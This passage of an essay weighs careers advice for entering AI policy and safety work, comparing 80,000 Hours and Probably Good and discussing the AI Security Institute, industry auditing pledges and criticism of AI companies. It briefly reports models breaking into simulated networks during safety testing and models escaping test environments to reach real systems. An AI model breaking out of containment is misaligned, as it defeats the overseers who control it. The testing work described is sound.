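80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes so long. But it thinks the civil service could be a good path for someone already relatively senior in it, as she is. She may not need to change employer, because her department oversees national laboratories that house some of the country's main supercomputers, and it studies how AI could create new weaknesses in power grids.

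80,000 Hours would probably encourage her to move towards that work soon. This is an inference from Todd's comparison of the graduate and the official. She has already built her career capital, so short timelines are a reason to use it now. An adviser there would probably also question whether climate change should come first. If she wanted help with the move, she could try Successif, a service that advises experienced professionals who want to work on AI risk.

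Probably Good's advice to her also has to be inferred, mainly from its July 2026 recommendations and its policy guide. Because she is undecided, she falls outside the group it sends straight to 80,000 Hours. An adviser would probably compare AI and climate jobs, and ask whether her doubts were about the likelihood of a disaster or about how much weight to give future generations. The policy guide includes ways to test her fit.

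Moving from climate work to AI could make sense for her even if she is unsure about AI. Suppose a year of AI work is worth three years of climate work if the case for prioritising AI is right, and half a year if it is wrong. If she thinks the case has a probability p of being right, a year of AI work is worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p) years of climate work, which is more than one whenever p is above 20%. An 80,000 Hours adviser might argue for a higher value than three, while one from Probably Good would be more likely to help her choose her own numbers. If her doubts are moral, though, she may have no common scale for comparing the two kinds of work.

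A temporary assignment to an AI team in her department would fit both sets of advice. 80,000 Hours mentions such assignments as a way to learn where influence in government really lies, and she would find out whether she was good at the work before giving up her present job. She would still have to decide for herself how likely an AI catastrophe is.

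## How strong is the case for looking beyond EA organisations to influence AI?

The advice to look beyond EA organisations for ways to influence AI depends on three claims. The first is that companies and governments make most of the important decisions. The second is that EA organisations have too few jobs, and that lists of approved jobs leave out many jobs elsewhere. The third is that broad careers advice changes what people do. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

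### Who makes the decisions about AI

AI companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Governments can set limits, test the models themselves or do nothing. Britain has chosen to test models through its AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. The institute says it has tested more than 30 of them.

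On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody had planted a way in. The institute had reported the first success against a small, weakly defended network only that April. It ran the December tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. But ministers can learn from them what could happen if the safeguards failed, and few employers can offer that kind of work.

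In the United States, the White House announced on 3 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But if the companies keep their word, they will need staff for six internal teams, and the auditors will need people who can check those teams' work.

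People with the technical skills for AI policy work are scarce, according to 80,000 Hours' career profile *Technical governance*. Its example is the limits the US put on chip exports in October 2022. The rules restricted chips above a certain level of performance, and within months Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers with one specification altered just enough to avoid the restrictions. 80,000 Hours thinks a computer science degree is often enough to be useful in Washington. It also thinks there are far more open roles than qualified people, but it gives no count of vacancies, so this is an informed judgement. The AI Security Institute also describes itself as "scaling quickly".

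Nonprofits still matter. 80,000 Hours credits think tank researchers with many of the most important ideas about governing AI, and calls the nonprofit METR a leader in checking models for dangerous capabilities. But these organisations usually lack the power to make the decisions. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a nonprofit published a statement attacking the company, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it within a week. The sale still raised over $81 billion, a record, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The statement may yet affect regulators or job applicants, but it didn't put off enough investors to prevent a record sale.

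### How much one employee can change

Someone can work where decisions are made without having a say in them. In a job advertisement from July 2026, the AI Security Institute promised applicants "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, but most of its engineers will presumably never use them. The institute also depends on developers' willingness to cooperate, and developers decide what to do about a bad result.

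The UK AI Security Institute's record on this point is mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving and that the institute is working with companies to strengthen them. However, companies have their own reasons to improve safeguards, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

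One reply to the objection is that the institute is small, so one tester among 100 can be responsible for a whole line of work, which is rarely true in a large ministry. The second reply is that other governments copy the institute, so a good method for testing a model could spread well beyond the team that invented it. The Star reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that had some similarities to the British approach.

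This varies so much between jobs that an applicant should ask about the specific job. At one of the six American companies, she could ask whether the new safety team can delay a release and who reads its findings. The companies say they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A safety team can appeal over a product manager who wants to launch on time if it reports to that committee, but not if it reports to the product manager.

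### Safety jobs at AI companies

A more serious worry is that a talented person might help an AI company do something dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He thought both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

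The statement published before the share sale came two months later. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised it, and its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), they accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety "to court investors, employees, and the public". CAIS added that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (summarised in Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

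The signatories include both Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason. The statement does not ask Anthropic's staff to leave. Its point about employees is the most useful one for a job-seeker. If a reputation for safety helps the company recruit, she should give that reputation less weight than evidence about the job.

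The criticism extends beyond Anthropic. Coxon made the same charge against OpenAI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report critical of companies across the industry. Some of those companies had once broadly prohibited military uses of their models and now work with armed forces. The French developer Mistral replied that the report's approach penalised companies that let customers download and adapt their models. It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone was also a risk.

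Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, and shortly before Coxon resigned it said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". There is some evidence for this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, though better containment would have made the pauses unnecessary.

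The main argument for joining such a company is that it will keep building powerful models whoever takes the job, so it should employ careful people. 80,000 Hours calls governance work inside the leading companies "critically important", because their internal choices affect what they release and what regulators learn. It also tells readers to consider the usual concerns about working there before applying.

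Much of the disagreement is about whether safety work changes the pace of development. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a safety team can cut that to 4%. If the company was going to release two models anyway, the team lowers the total risk from about 9.8% to 7.8%. But if the company would have released only one without the team, and the team's work gives managers the confidence to release a second, the total risk rises from 5% to 7.8%. The team would then have to cut the risk of each model to about 2.5% to keep the total at 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how two well-informed people could agree that a team does good technical work and still disagree about whether to join it.

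Some jobs avoid most of this problem. Protecting a company's models from theft, or testing them for dangerous capabilities, does less to speed up development than making them more useful to customers. Much of the testing also happens outside the companies, at the AI Security Institute and at auditors such as METR. Jobs there pay less, and outsiders see less of the companies' work, but for someone undecided about the companies, an outside testing job looks like the safer choice.

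### Competition for EA jobs

The case for the second claim begins with the number of applicants. In mid-2025 Siobhan Ball wrote on the EA Forum that she had applied for about 25 EA-aligned roles since January, and that every one had attracted hundreds of candidates. In the discussion of her post *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), she said most had drawn 300 to 400, and one job at Open Philanthropy more than 1,200. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the five hiring rounds she had run there drew between 91 and 137 applicants each.

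These counts exaggerate the competition somewhat. One commenter thought at least 800 of the 1,200 applications were hopeless or barely serious. He also expected a job search outside EA to take more than 100 applications, so Ball's 25 rejections or near-misses might not be unusual. The figures cover several causes, and nobody in the discussion had comparable ones for the AI Security Institute or the AI companies. They show that applying only to EA organisations is risky, but not that mainstream employers are easier to get into.

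Employers, meanwhile, complain that they can't find the right people. Animal Advocacy Careers had to repost 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered high-impact between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the rest. In a later discussion (Nick, 2026, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*), Conor Barnes of the 80,000 Hours job board gave two explanations: applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or knowledge of AI safety a role requires, and many organisations don't have enough managers to take on more staff.

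Nick, one of his critics, asked why funders don't spend more on training managers if managers are the bottleneck. Another commenter compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. A third thought that EA organisations put too much weight on experience within EA, so that someone with a couple of years of it could be hired over a more senior outsider. If he is right, an experienced manager may do better with an employer that values her past work.

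Ball's thread also has some rare evidence on how much better an employer's first-choice candidate is than the second choice, which matters a great deal to the argument from counterfactual impact. In a survey, leaders of EA organisations put the difference at a median of $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. One commenter calculated that, taken literally, these figures meant the first choice working about two-thirds of full-time hours would be as valuable as the second choice working full-time. A gap that large would put the nonprofit in the earlier worked example slightly ahead of the government post.

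He did not take them literally, though. Hiring is noisy, and he suspected that running the same round five times might produce three or four different winners. Ball added that only seven people had answered the survey. The true gap is probably smaller, at least for junior jobs, and a smaller gap favours the less obvious post.

### What lists of approved jobs leave out

In 2019 Ardenlk, a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours, explained how its advice could overemphasise EA organisations. The post, *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, was a personal opinion. 80,000 Hours had few staff, and their knowledge had grown outwards from the centre of the EA movement. They would rarely miss a vacancy at an EA organisation, but they never heard about many good jobs elsewhere. Readers could then wrongly assume that 80,000 Hours had rejected jobs it had never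 assessed.

Ardenlk thought that roles outside explicitly EA organisations were most people's best options. Many readers of the advice imagined one list of the world's careers, ranked by impact, and felt like failures if they couldn't get something near the top. Ardenlk suggested that they instead think of a personal list, containing only the jobs open to them and ranked partly by what other people will do.

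80,000 Hours has since written detailed guides to government work, so the criticism is less true of American AI policy than it was. It still applies to smaller countries. In a 2024 talk, *Navigating Job Opportunities Beyond the 80k Job Board*, Maria Bækkelie, who used to choose jobs for the board, explained how to look beyond its mostly British, American and remote listings. She warned of an "approval stamp" effect, where people restrict themselves to jobs that the board has endorsed. Any selective list could have this effect, including Probably Good's highlighted roles. How often it happens is unknown, since neither Ardenlk nor Bækkelie measured it.

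A long list has the opposite fault of leaving the hardest part of the selection to the reader. Reading Probably Good's 1,600 job advertisements at ten minutes each would take about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Someone interested in AI would start with a fraction of them, but would still have to distinguish a team that can stop a dangerous release from one that writes reassuring documents. Newcomers, who are the most likely to need a job board, are bad at making this distinction.

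Probably Good would presumably reply that it offers filters and free advice as well as the list. That helps, but its advisers can't look into every employer either. For AI jobs, a reasonable compromise is to start from a decision one wants to influence rather than from a list. A job seeker who has read about the new auditing commitments can look up which firms the six companies hire and whether those firms are recruiting. She may find vacancies that neither board has listed, and she will already know what the work is meant to influence.

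### Does broad advice change careers?

In May 2026 Probably Good published the highlights of an assessment of its own impact, covering roughly the previous year and a half. It had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. More than 190 people had changed their career plans. More than 380 people had taken over 1,100 "positive career actions", which include volunteering, donating and going to events. Its advisers had held more than 500 calls, and its job board was getting over 150,000 clicks a year.

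If 85 career moves is 17 times the earlier number, the earlier number was about five, so almost any success would look like rapid growth. The 85 is more informative than the growth rate. If Probably Good spent its two-year grant of $2 million evenly and had no other income, each move cost about $18,000, ignoring everything else it did in that time. That would be cheap for a person who goes on to do decades of valuable work, but expensive for one who would have made the same move without help.

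Ball, who had started the thread about talent, asked how Probably Good tells the two apart. It replied that it asks people how likely they would have been to change careers without its services, reads any comments they add, and looks at which services they used. Someone who had several advising calls is more plausibly a success than someone who clicked on one advertisement. Probably Good called the method "very much a work in progress".

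The answers can greatly change how many moves Probably Good can take credit for. If the 85 people thought, on average, that they had a 60% chance of making the move anyway, the number would be about 34. But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Some may give Probably Good too much credit out of gratitude, while others who worked hard for a job may prefer to credit themselves. Even an accurate answer wouldn't show whether the employer would have hired someone just as good, or whether the new job does more for the world than the old one.

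Probably Good did not say how many of the 85 went to work on AI, or how many joined mainstream employers rather than EA organisations. The only hire anyone identified in the discussion was at FarmKind, a charity concerned with factory farming. The figures are fair evidence that a broad careers service can help people change jobs, but they are no evidence that it gets people into AI work outside the movement.

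80,000 Hours measures its job board's results mainly by asking employers. It surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributed to the board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about 21% of the top candidates. The typical employer rated it 8 out of 10, although weak applications had increased since 2024. Placements recorded since 2018 include some in AI, such as places on the Horizon Fellowship and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

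| | Probably Good | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | More than 85 career moves | About 181 new placements |
| Services covered | Its services in general | Job board only |
| Main source of evidence | The people it helped | Employers |
| What that source can't know | Who else the employer would have hired | Whether the person would have found the job anyway |

80,000 Hours' figure leaves out anyone who changed careers because of a podcast or an advising call, and a placement can be a fellowship or a volunteer post, so the comparison doesn't show that 80,000 Hours is twice as effective. The amount of advice is easier to compare than the results. 80,000 Hours planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, while Probably Good took much longer to reach 500.

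Each organisation could learn from asking the other's questions. Probably Good could ask employers how the people it sent them compared with the next-best applicants, and 80,000 Hours could ask the people it placed what they would have done otherwise. Because people have to apply for advising, either service could also run a better test. It could choose at random among its borderline applicants, then check a year later which of them were working on AI, and for whom. That would give it a fair idea of what the calls had changed.
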